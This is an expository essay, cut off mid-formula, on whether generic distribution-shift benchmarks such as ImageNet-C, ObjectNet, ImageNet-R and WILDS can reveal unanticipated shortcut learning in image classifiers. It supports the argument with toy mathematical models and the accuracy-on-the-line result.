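# Generic distribution-shift benchmarks as tests for unanticipated shortcuts

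## Shortcuts, changed data and the hope for a test without a hypothesis

An image classifier is a computer program that gives each picture a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Its developers collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the program (the model) until its answers mostly match the labels. The developers do not write the rules for telling cows from camels themselves. They then measure how often the model is right on pictures kept out of training. When those pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, a high score is good evidence that the model will do well on more pictures from that collection. It is much weaker evidence about how the model reaches its answers, because a model can be right for a reason that holds only in that collection.

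The standard example is a model that fails to recognise cows on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one photograph of cows by the sea, none of its top five labels named an animal, and they instead described the water, the beach and the absence of people. For another, its most specific label for the animal was "mammal". In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) take such failures as a sign that the model uses grass to predict cows. This is plausible, since most photographs of cows show them on grass, but a beach also differs from a pasture in its light and in the colours around the animal.

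A *cue* is any feature of the input that a model uses to reach its answer, legitimate or not, so horns and grass can both be cues. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label can change elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. *In-distribution* (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data come from a different one. For example, Beery and her co-authors also trained a classifier on wildlife pictures from ten fixed cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of the animal pictures that the same cameras took on other days (ID) and 41% of those from nine cameras at new locations (OOD).

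Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for a correlation between two things with no causal link between them. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. A statistician would call the correlation between tides and brightness spurious, yet it is stable and could be used to predict tides. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they examined, only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common objection to a correlation, found in 44% of the papers, was that it fails to generalise to new data, which is the sense that matters here.

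### Testing for a cue that someone suspects

Testing for a suspected cue is fairly simple in principle. A *targeted test* changes or removes that cue, leaves the rest of the input alone, and checks whether the model's answers get worse. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built one for backgrounds using pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that much of the field uses to train models. They cut the main object out of each picture and pasted it onto a new background. In one version, the background came from another picture of the same class, so a dog appeared against scenery typical of dog pictures. In the other, it came from a class chosen at random. Both versions carry the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a model depends on a matching background. For models trained on ImageNet,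 the difference was between 6 and 14 percentage points.

The comparison is informative because the two versions differ so little, but it was only possible because earlier research had already pointed to backgrounds. If a model recognised dogs by the texture of their fur and ignored their shape, the test would not detect this, because the fur stays the same when the background changes. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes the same limit for all methods that perturb the input, which generally need a domain expert to choose the perturbation.

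Explanations of a model's answers, at least of the three kinds tested in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), do not remove the need to suspect a particular shortcut first. Such explanations can, for instance, highlight the parts of a picture that contributed most to the answer. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added an artificial signal to one class of training images, such as a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of one age group, and checked that the resulting models depended on it. In a user study with 200 participants, people who had no prior knowledge of the signal could not detect this reliance with any of the methods. Among participants who knew what to look for, only one method helped, and only with visible signals.

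### The hope for a general test

A *generic benchmark* is a test set of changed data that was not designed to isolate a particular cue. ImageNet-C, for example, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to ordinary ImageNet test pictures. ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual viewpoints and on unusual backgrounds, ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions, and WILDS gathers shifts that arise in practice, such as a move to new hospitals or new wildlife cameras. The hope is that a broad enough change will disturb whatever unstable cue a model uses, so that its accuracy drops and the developers learn that something is wrong without having to guess what beforehand.

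Geirhos and his co-authors gave the idea its best-known statement. In their toy problem, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network could solve the task in at least three ways, by using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work on ID pictures, so ID accuracy doesn't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to new positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

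Geirhos and colleagues conclude from cases like this that OOD testing is "the single most important recommendation that we can make", and that such tests should become the rule rather than the exception. In the article's preprint, they also hope that a simple and effective procedure will emerge that could replace ID testing as the standard.

A simple piece of mathematics supports the recommendation. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on the automatic choice of algorithms, splits the input into a core feature c and a spurious feature s. During training, s carries information about the correct answer y that c lacks. In deployment it carries none. Now suppose that y is a number and that we score a model h by its squared error. Write m for the average of y given c, which is the best possible prediction on the deployment data, and g for the model's own answer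 averaged over s with c held fixed. With E for the average over deployment data, the error then splits exactly into three parts:

E(y − h)² = E(y − m)² + E(m − g)² + E(h − g)²

The first part is noise that no model could avoid. The middle part is the error in the model's average answer for each value of c. The last part is above zero whenever the model's answer still varies with s after c is fixed, so that variation adds to the model's error.

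That is encouraging, but the argument assumes that s has lost its extra information in the new data, and a benchmark may not bring this about. Blurring a photograph of a cow on a pasture, for example, still leaves the cow on a pasture. In the toy problem, a test that randomised the size of the shapes would make a model that counts pixels fail, but not one that uses location. Another practical difficulty is that a test score gives only the sum of the three parts, not the last one separately.

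The definition of a shortcut can hide this gap. Geirhos et al. define a shortcut as a rule that succeeds on ID tests and fails on OOD tests, which makes it sound as if any OOD test would expose it. The definition supports only the claim that for every shortcut, some change of data exposes it. The hope behind generic benchmarks needs a stronger claim that doesn't follow from this one, namely that a single feasible change, or a modest collection of them, exposes every shortcut worth worrying about.

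A more ambitious version appears in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025), a theoretical paper on why brains and artificial networks come to represent the world in similar ways. Dittrich and Kinne argue that systems which exploit unstable correlations are at a disadvantage that grows as their environments become more diverse. If so, a benchmark with enough diversity should eventually put any system that relies on a shortcut at a large disadvantage. But Bell and Wang point out that no model can generalise to every possible distribution, since any correlation fails in some distributions, and that researchers rarely specify which distributions they have in mind. Even a "natural" change of photographs could mean a move to another city or to another continent, and a correlation might survive the first change but not the second. The designer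 of a generic benchmark therefore doesn't have to guess the cue, but still has to guess which differences between datasets matter.

Geirhos and his co-authors did not recommend just any changed data. They set three conditions for a good OOD test:

- The test data must clearly differ in distribution from the training data, although people need not be able to see the difference.
- The task must have a well-defined intended solution. A model that learned from photographs has no right answer to give on white noise, so white noise makes a useless test.
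- Most current models should struggle with it, because many conceivable tests are uninteresting and effort is limited.

They expected such tests to need replacing as models improved, and warned that benchmarks tend to become less useful as measures once they become targets.

None of the three conditions requires that the change affect the feature a model relies on, so a test can meet all of them and still miss the shortcut. Such a requirement would be hard to write for a cue that nobody has thought of. The third condition is only partly helpful here, because models may struggle either because the new data break a shortcut or because the pictures are blurry and much of the legitimate information is gone. The same article lists promising benchmarks under one heading, including both generic tests, such as ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, and targeted ones, such as pictures that combine the shape of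 a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. It does not claim that the generic tests would be enough alone.

### Detecting reliance and identifying the cue

It is easy to confuse the claim that a generic benchmark *detects reliance*, meaning that a poor score shows the model uses some spurious feature, with the claim that it *identifies the cue*, meaning that the score shows which feature that is. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction between types of test in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Average performance on a shifted dataset (their examples are ImageNet-C and ObjectNet) can help to diagnose that a model has learned poor habits, but averaging can hide the detail. To find a particular habit, they recommend matched sets, which are made by modifying a single input in a known way to check whether the model's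 output changes when it should not.

The wildlife camera results show that a fall in accuracy can reveal little about its cause. Background is an obvious possible cause, because each camera photographs the same patch of ground for months. Beery and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on pictures cropped closely around the animal. Cropping reduced errors at both familiar and new locations, but the error rate was still 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, a larger proportional increase than before. These two error rates don't show whether the remaining background matters a good deal or whether something else that changes between cameras is responsible, such as the lighting, the angle or the type of flash.

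Even detection, the more modest claim, can fail. A low score may not come from a shortcut. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that when a classifier is weak, as in telling many dog breeds apart, its mistakes often come from too little learning or from confusion between similar classes. Good scores can also mislead. In the same paper, two classifiers with strong accuracy on a task involving glasses relied on quite different spurious features.

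Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested whether OOD scores reveal shortcuts, which they say earlier work in this area mostly assumes. They studied models that answer a question by picking out a passage of text, and measured how far each model depended on five known shortcuts, such as preferring an answer close to words from the question. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with the rankings by OOD accuracy, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.75 for a dataset of news articles but only 0.09 for one of questions typed into a search engine, far below the 0.70 for an ordinary ID test. They attribute this partly to shortcuts that the datasets share, since a shortcut learned in training can still produce correct answers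 on the supposedly different data. The study covers few models and only shortcuts that researchers already knew, but it is a reason to check whether each benchmark detects shortcuts.

How much one needs to know beyond the presence of a shortcut depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to repair a model must know the cue or have a good guess at it. Someone deciding whether to act on the model's answers may need less. One position in the theory of knowledge holds that reliability is enough to justify using a model's outputs. On that view, a doctor could rely on a diagnostic model without knowing how it works, provided that it is right often enough on her patients. But ID accuracy is evidence of reliability only for cases like those in the training data, and a shortcut causes errors on other cases. The doctor therefore needs evidence from conditions in which an unknown cue would fail. She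 cannot deliberately choose those conditions because she does not know the cue, so a generic benchmark is useful to her only to the extent that it happens to include them.

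## What the benchmark designers chose to change

Benchmark designers chose what to change and what to leave alone, usually with some weakness of existing models in mind. Those choices determine whether a generic benchmark includes conditions in which an unknown cue would fail. Because the designers explain their choices in their papers, readers can work out fairly well, before looking at any model's score, which cues each benchmark could disturb.

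### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues use the term *stress test* for an evaluation that probes behaviour which ordinary ID testing leaves unchecked. They distinguish three kinds:

- A *stratified* test divides an ordinary test set by some recorded feature, such as skin type, and compares the model's performance across the groups.
- A *shifted* test measures average performance on data from a new distribution. Researchers can get such data by transforming the old inputs, by changing how they collect new ones, or by switching to another instrument.
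- A *contrastive* test compares the model's answers to an input and to modified copies of it (the matched sets described earlier).

When the cue is unknown, the stratified test works only if someone happened to record the relevant feature, and the contrastive test works only if someone picked the right modification by chance. The shifted test needs only data from a different distribution, so it is the natural form for a generic benchmark. ImageNet-C, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R are shifted tests, while WILDS combines shifted and stratified tests.

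### Corrupted photographs

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by running ImageNet test pictures through 15 algorithms. Three add noise, four blur the picture, four imitate snow, frost, fog and bright daylight, and four imitate digital damage such as pixelation and heavy compression. Each has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every picture.

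Some corruptions do more harm than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write E(c, s) for the model's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and A(c, s) for AlexNet's. The corruption error for c is

CE(c) = [E(c,1) + E(c,2) + … + E(c,5)] / [A(c,1) + A(c,2) + … + A(c,5)]

The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

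ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted pictures. But it also made far fewer errors on clean ones (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error rate from its error rates on corrupted pictures. ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on this measure, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's. The plain mCE is a poor guide to shortcuts because a model can score well on it simply by being accurate on clean pictures.

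Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that their work would lead to networks that "do not rely on spurious correlations". Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, can serve that aim for only some cues. Noise may destroy the fine texture of a cow's coat, but neither noise nor blur removes the pasture or changes the cow's pose. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) also points out that ImageNet-C contains no occlusions, translations or rotations.

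Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier research in which training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it well enough for other types. Partly for this reason, they discourage training on the 15 corruptions and supply four others for tuning. A good score on blurred pictures is therefore limited evidence of how a network handles other kinds of blur, and even weaker evidence of how it handles scenery.

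### New photographs and drawings

ObjectNet changes the background and the pose of objects, which ImageNet-C does not. To build it, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph household objects in their own homes. The instructions for each photograph specified the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), the rotation of the object (one of 50) and the viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). An animated box on the worker's phone showed the pose. The researchers showed no pictures of the object itself, to avoid steering workers towards particular examples of it.

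ObjectNet randomizes the room, rotation and viewpoint. In most collections of photographs, a kettle is usually upright and in a kitchen, so the room and rotation help to predict the object. They no longer do when they are chosen at random, so for these three features ObjectNet comes close to meeting the assumption behind the squared-error formula above, that the spurious feature no longer carries extra information in the new data.

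The finished test has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, of which 113 match classes in ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues ran six ImageNet-trained models, published between 2012 and 2018, on the matching classes. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. One of them, ResNet-152, had a top guess that was right only 29% of the time. In a preliminary check, people recognised about 95% of the objects, so the photographs were not unreadable.

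Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the fall to the three controls, which are room, rotation and viewpoint. For each class, they ranked the rooms from best to worst for ResNet-152, then averaged over classes. The gap between the best and worst room was about 15 points. The same procedure gave gaps of 20 points for rotation and 15 for viewpoint.

This breakdown is weaker evidence than it looks, because ranking the rooms after seeing the results produces a gap even if the rooms differ only by chance. Each class has about 160 photographs, or about 40 per room. A model that was right 29% of the time in every room would still show an average gap of about 15 points between its best and worst rooms, or somewhat less if its accuracy varied a lot between classes. The overall fall is far too large to be chance, but the ranking gives little indication of how much of it comes from the room.

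Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that some correlations remain. Some objects are more likely than others to appear in someone's hand, and some come in typical colours. Others are hard to rotate, so pose still correlates with class. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) also notes that the dataset is biased, since it contains only common indoor objects that people can move.

ImageNet-R grew out of a more specific suspicion that image classifiers rely too much on texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) had tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures designed so that shape and texture disagree. A ResNet-50's top answer for the cat with elephant skin mentioned earlier was "Indian elephant".

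For *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues wanted pictures with unusual textures that people had made for other reasons. The builders of ImageNet had told their annotators to accept only photographs, so Hendrycks and colleagues collected the kinds of images those annotators had left out. They searched mainly on Flickr for cartoons, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos, toys and other renditions. Paid annotators and then graduate students checked the results, leaving 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary pictures of these classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

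The training methods that helped most fit the suspicion about texture fairly well. Repainting the training pictures in the styles of artworks, which scrambles their texture, lowered the error on ImageNet-R to 58.5%, and combining two other methods that distort pictures lowered it to 53.2%. Pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data lowered it only to 62.8%.

But even the best of these models was wrong more than half the time, and drawings differ from photographs in more than texture. A line drawing also lacks colour and often has no background, while a cartoon may exaggerate the outline. A model that relies on texture would therefore be expected to do worse on ImageNet-R, but so would one that relies on natural colour or scenery.

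### Splits by hospital, camera and year

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) adapts ten existing datasets, without altering pictures or commissioning new ones. Each example carries a record of its origin, and *WILDS* uses that record to split the examples between training and test. In some datasets, the test examples come from sources that are absent from training. In others, the sources are the same, but the score is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which makes the test stratified. Several datasets combine new sources with worst-group scoring.

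The wildlife dataset, iWildCam, has about 203,000 pictures from 323 automatic cameras in several countries. Models train on pictures from 243 cameras, and the main test uses 48 others. The official score, macro F1, averages a model's performance on each species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 on the familiar cameras to 31.0 on the new ones. Plain accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, so how serious the problem appears depends heavily on the choice of score.

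Camelyon17 consists of small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues used three hospitals for training and a fourth for tuning. They tested on the hospital whose patches looked most unlike the others. Average accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital. Earlier research had found that hospitals in similar datasets differ mainly in how they stain their slides, so staining was the main suspected cause from the start.

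FMoW tests how models handle change over time. The model must identify the use of a building or piece of land from a satellite picture. Models train on pictures from before 2013 and are tested on pictures from 2016 or later, and the score is accuracy in the region of the world where they do worst. The differences in accuracy between regions appeared only when the test pictures were newer than the training pictures, so a test of time alone or region alone would have missed them.

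A model could also score lower on new data because the new data are harder. Koh and colleagues give the example that if wheat grows more densely in the test countries, single heads will be harder to pick out in photographs, whatever the model learned in training. Where they could, they therefore trained a second model partly on data from the test source and compared the two models on the same test pictures. For Camelyon17, moving one of the test hospital's ten slides into training raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. At least half of the drop in accuracy at that hospital therefore seems to occur because the original model hadn't trained on its slides.

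WILDS cannot show how often a change of data source lowers accuracy, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets on which standard models did much worse after the change. They tested others, including several splits of Amazon and Yelp reviews, and left them out when accuracy fell only modestly. A model can keep its accuracy because it learned the task properly or because its shortcut works equally well on both sources, and this selection rule excludes both kinds of case. Researchers still used the official splits of iWildCam, Camelyon17 and FMoW in 2025, for instance in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*.

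### How much each designer had to guess

All of these designers guessed at which changes would matter, but some guesses were much more specific than others. In the test with pasted backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues named a single cue, the background, and changed only that. ObjectNet targets a family of suspected cues related to setting and pose, and ImageNet-R targets one related to texture and other surface detail. Hendrycks and Dietterich listed common ways that pictures deteriorate, which is a guess more about what cameras and software do to pictures than about what models use. For most of WILDS, the designers guessed only at a source of variation in the data, such as the hospital or the year.

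ImageNetV2, a later test set, relies on even fewer assumptions, since its designers chose no axis of change and tried to repeat ImageNet's original procedure. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that accuracy nevertheless fell by 11 to 14%, and that other researchers then estimated that most of the fall came from a statistical bias in how the new pictures had been selected. When designers don't decide what should change, nobody can say which cues the test disturbs, or whether it disturbs any.

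How designers produce a change does not show how much they assumed about how models would fail. Koh and colleagues sort earlier benchmarks by how they were built, which puts ImageNet-C with Xiao and colleagues' test because both transform existing pictures. Datasets in the same suite can also differ in how much their designers assumed. In WILDS, for example, CivilComments is close to a targeted test. Models must label online comments as toxic or not. The designers suspected in advance that models would treat the mere mention of a group, such as Muslims or women, as a sign of toxicity, and they scored each model on the group where it did worst.

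Designers who guess that a variable matters can split the data by it only if someone recorded it. Koh and colleagues could split by hospital because the slides were labelled by hospital. They mention research in which the scanner or the technician within one hospital affected models considerably, but their split does not separate technicians. The table shows what each design changes and leaves alone. The last column lists cues that a model could use without losing much accuracy on the test. These cues are inferred from the designs, not from observations of models using them.

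| Suite | What varies | What stays fixed | Which cues could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage | Object, pose, scenery and composition | Scenery; usual pose; other objects that tend to be in the picture |
| ObjectNet | Room, rotation and viewpoint | Indoor setting; movable objects, mostly centred and in full view | Typical colours and materials; a hand holding the object |
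| ImageNet-R | Medium and style, and with them texture | The class, and often its familiar outline | Outline alone; conventional surroundings, such as the sea behind a cartoon lighthouse |
| Camelyon17 (WILDS) | Hospital, and with it staining, equipment and patients | Country, patch size and the rules for selecting patches | Traces of the selection rules; practices that all five hospitals share |
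| iWildCam (WILDS) | Camera, and with it background, light and mix of species | Fixed cameras that movement or heat triggers | Time of day, if a species is active at the same hours everywhere |
| FMoW (WILDS) | Year, with a separate score for each region | View from above; the same regions in training and test | Regional landscapes and building styles that last for decades |

The best argument for guessing only an axis of variation, such as the hospital, is that the designer doesn't need to know what changes along it. Hospitals differ in their stains, scanners and patients, and probably in ways that nobody has listed. A model that relies on a cue that differs between hospitals may fail at a new one, even if nobody suspected that cue.

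Hendrycks and colleagues give an example in the paper that introduced ImageNet-R. They trained models to recognise types of business from street photographs taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, then tested them on photographs that differed in camera, year or country, one at a time. A ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2% to 28.6% with an older camera, to at most 28.3% with photographs from earlier years, and to 56.7% with photographs from France. Some of that last increase may come from legitimate features, since a French pharmacy does look different, but the test exposed a weakness without anyone naming a cue in advance. Attention turned to French architecture and shop design only after the results.

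A benchmark built on a guess about one family of changes can also detect reliance on cues outside that family. Hendrycks and Dietterich used ImageNet-C to test a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and artistically repainted pictures. Its mean corruption error (mCE) was 69.3, compared with 76.7 for a ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary pictures. The repainting was meant to reduce reliance on texture, which none of ImageNet-C's corruptions was designed to test. This result is only suggestive, because more varied training pictures may help for other reasons.

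A benchmark can expose an unanticipated shortcut only if the cue varies along the chosen axis and its relation to the label weakens when it does. Testing on one new source may not be enough. In Camelyon17, accuracy was 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, so a tester with only the fourth hospital's slides would have seen a much smaller problem. The fourth hospital's figure is somewhat inflated because Koh and colleagues used that hospital to choose when to stop training, but they also conclude that testing at a single new hospital may be insufficient.

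Adding more hospitals would not expose a shortcut that comes from how the dataset was built. Koh and colleagues labelled a patch as tumour if its central region contained even one pixel of tumour. They kept a patch without tumour only if normal tissue filled at least 20% of that region. Any patch in the dataset with an almost empty centre must therefore be a tumour patch, whichever hospital it comes from. Such patches may be rare, and a model might not learn this rule, but one that did would classify them correctly at all five hospitals and might fail on slides cut into patches differently.

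## Mathematical results: when a change of data can expose a cue

A benchmark that varies the right cue may still fail to expose a model that relies on it, because the cue's relation to the label has to weaken enough. In a toy problem with two features, we can calculate how much it must weaken. The amount is larger than one might expect, because a cue can still be worth using after it becomes less reliable.

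### Two features and a threshold

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a classifier takes two numbers as input. The core feature c equals y plus noise, and the spurious feature s equals y plus separate noise. Both noise terms are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so c and s are equally informative in training. In the OOD data, s equals r times y plus noise, while c is defined as before. At r = 1 nothing changes, at r = 0 the spurious feature has no relation to the label, and at r = −1 it predicts the opposite label as strongly as it predicted the correct one in training.

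A core-only classifier answers +1 whenever c is positive. It is right unless the noise in c outweighs the label, so its accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An equal-weight classifier answers +1 whenever c + s is positive. In the training data this sum has mean 2y and variance 2, which gives an accuracy of Φ(2/√2) = 92.1%. OOD, the mean is (1 + r)y and the variance is still 2, so

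OOD accuracy of the equal-weight classifier = Φ((1 + r)/√2)

| r | Core-only, OOD | Equal-weight, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The equal-weight classifier does worse OOD than the core-only one if (1 + r)/√2 is below 1, or equivalently if r is below √2 − 1 (about 0.414). At r = 0.5, the spurious feature has lost half its strength, but the equal-weight classifier still scores slightly higher, so a tester who ranked the two by OOD accuracy would choose the one that uses the shortcut.

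The squared-error formula given earlier covers only the case r = 0. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* states the corresponding restriction that the proof applies only to the part of a feature that loses its relation to the label. Features that change between settings usually also carry some information that stays valid, and values of r between 0 and 1 describe this mixture.

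Lighter reliance on the spurious feature is harder to expose. If the classifier gives s a weight of w and c a weight of 1, its OOD accuracy is Φ((1 + wr)/√(1 + w²)), which is lower than the core-only classifier's when r is below (√(1 + w²) − 1)/w. For w = 0.2 that threshold is about 0.10, so the spurious feature must lose about 90% of its strength before the classifier falls behind. Even at r = 0 the classifier scores 83.7%, less than half a point behind. Reliance this light does little harm unless the correlation reverses, and at r = −1 the classifier scores 78.4%.

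### Falls in accuracy and what else can cause them

The tester might do better to look at how much each classifier's accuracy drops. At r = 0.5 the equal-weight classifier loses more than six points and the core-only one loses nothing. A drop reliably indicates a shortcut here, but only because the example leaves the core feature unchanged. Changes in data usually affect the core feature too.

Suppose that the new data also multiply the mean of c by a, perhaps because the pictures are blurrier. The core-only classifier's accuracy becomes Φ(a), and the equal-weight classifier's becomes Φ((a + r)/√2). When a and r are both 0.8, accuracy falls from 84.1% to 78.8% for the core-only classifier and from 92.1% to 87.1% for the equal-weight one, so the classifier without a shortcut loses slightly more.

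The equal-weight score also depends only on the sum of a and r. It is 80.2% whether the spurious feature drops to a fifth of its strength and the core feature is intact, or the reverse happens. Ignoring s would raise accuracy to 84.1% in the first case and lower it to 57.9% in the second. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations that use pairs of shifts that leave the same trace. Keeping a covariate X gave better predictions when the shift affected a different variable, and dropping X was better when a large shift affected X itself.

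A change can also weaken a cue by adding noise to it. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) study a linear model in which each spurious feature is the target plus noise whose size depends on the environment. They prove that if the noise changes enough, adding one more spurious feature to a predictor lowers its ID error and raises its OOD error. In the two-feature example, this happens when the standard deviation of the noise in s rises by a factor of more than √3, or about 1.73. No amount of noise can push accuracy below 50%, but a strong enough reversal can.

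Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in which colour is correlated with the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses three versions of it, labelled +90%, +80% and −90%, with the correlation reversed in the last. Standard methods did well on the two positive versions and poorly on the negative one. A tester with only the positive versions would have had little reason to suspect colour, even though its relation to the label differs between them.

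Benchmarks also average over many examples, and a change may break the cue in only some of them. If s loses its relation to the label in a share q of the test examples, the equal-weight classifier scores lower than the core-only one when q exceeds about 50%. If the relation fully reverses in the affected examples, 19% is enough. The equal-weight classifier would therefore still score higher on a benchmark where the relation reverses in 10% of the pictures.

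### Why an unrelated change produces a straight line

Results so far concern one or two classifiers at a time. Researchers who test many models on the same pair of datasets often find that OOD accuracy is close to a linear function of ID accuracy, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. The line is clearest on the *probit scale*, which replaces each accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the number z for which Φ(z) = p. On this scale, an accuracy of 50% becomes 0 and 84.1% becomes 1.

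Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. The input is a list of d numbers. Given the label y, it follows a normal distribution with mean yμ, where μ is a fixed list of d numbers, and every entry has independent noise of standard deviation σ. In the shifted data, the noise becomes γσ and μ becomes

μ′ = αμ + βΔ

Here α shrinks or stretches the original signal, and β sets the size of a movement in a new direction Δ. That direction is drawn uniformly at random from all directions in d dimensions, independently of the classifier. A linear classifier multiplies the inputs by a list of weights θ, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

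|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) √(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

The proof is short. The classifier's total has mean y(θ·μ) and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight list, so the ID accuracy on the probit scale is θ·μ/(‖θ‖σ). Substituting the shifted mean and noise gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The slope α/γ, the ratio of how much of the signal survives to how much the noise grows, is the same for every classifier. Among classifiers of equal ID accuracy, only the last term differs, and it depends on how much the direction of the shift overlaps with the direction of the weights. If the two directions are unrelated and the space has many dimensions, they are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 1/√d, so the last term is nearly zero.

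If β/(γσ) = 1 and the bound is to hold with 95% probability, the error in 100 dimensions is at most 0.27 on the probit scale, so a classifier with a predicted OOD accuracy of 84.1% could score anywhere from 77% to 90%. In 100,000 dimensions the bound falls to 0.0086, or about 0.2 percentage points for the same classifier. Covering 1,000 classifiers at once raises that bound only to 0.015. Miller and his co-authors ran a simulation in 100,000 dimensions, and the linear classifiers followed the predicted line. So did nearest-neighbour and random-forest classifiers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

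Changing the data in a direction unrelated to what models use is therefore a poor way to find an unknown shortcut. It will barely separate a model that relies on a given cue from one with equal ID accuracy that does not. Adding more random directions would not help much, since each is also likely to be unrelated to the cue.

Real changes in data do not follow random directions. For example, hospitals differ in staining, which a tumour classifier may well use. The theorem can fail if the direction of the shift depends on the classifier, and Miller and colleagues show how easily. They picked one of their simulated classifiers and moved the data against its weights by a length of only 0.03, which is about ten times the typical overlap of a random direction in 100,000 dimensions. The line broke substantially, most of all for that classifier. A targeted test is a milder version of this procedure,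 because the tester also chooses the direction of change to match a suspected dependence.

The two-feature example fits into the same framework. The training means of c and s are (1, 1), and the OOD means (1, r) can be written as

(1, r) = ((1 + r)/2)(1, 1) + ((1 − r)/2)(1, −1)

The equal-weight classifier, which uses the shortcut, adds c and s, so the last part cancels and the classifier lies exactly on a line with slope (1 + r)/2. The core-only classifier benefits from that part and lies (1 − r)/2 above the line, so the outlier here is the classifier that doesn't use the shortcut. At r = 0, its accuracy is 84.1%, compared with the 69.1% predicted by the line.

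### When small dependences add up

In the model of Miller and his co-authors, many small overlaps cancel because the shift is as likely to help as to hurt. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, analyse a case in which they accumulate. They divide the inputs into signal features, which determine the label, and nuisance features, which do not. Only the nuisance features shift. The learned classifier uses m of them, with weights between τ and M in size, and on average the shift works against those weights by at least λ per unit of weight. Write C for the largest total that the classifier gives to any input it labels positive, and σ now for the spread of the shift in each feature. Provided that C is no larger than mτλ, the probability that the shift turns a positive answer negative is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), with

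Γ = m(τλ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

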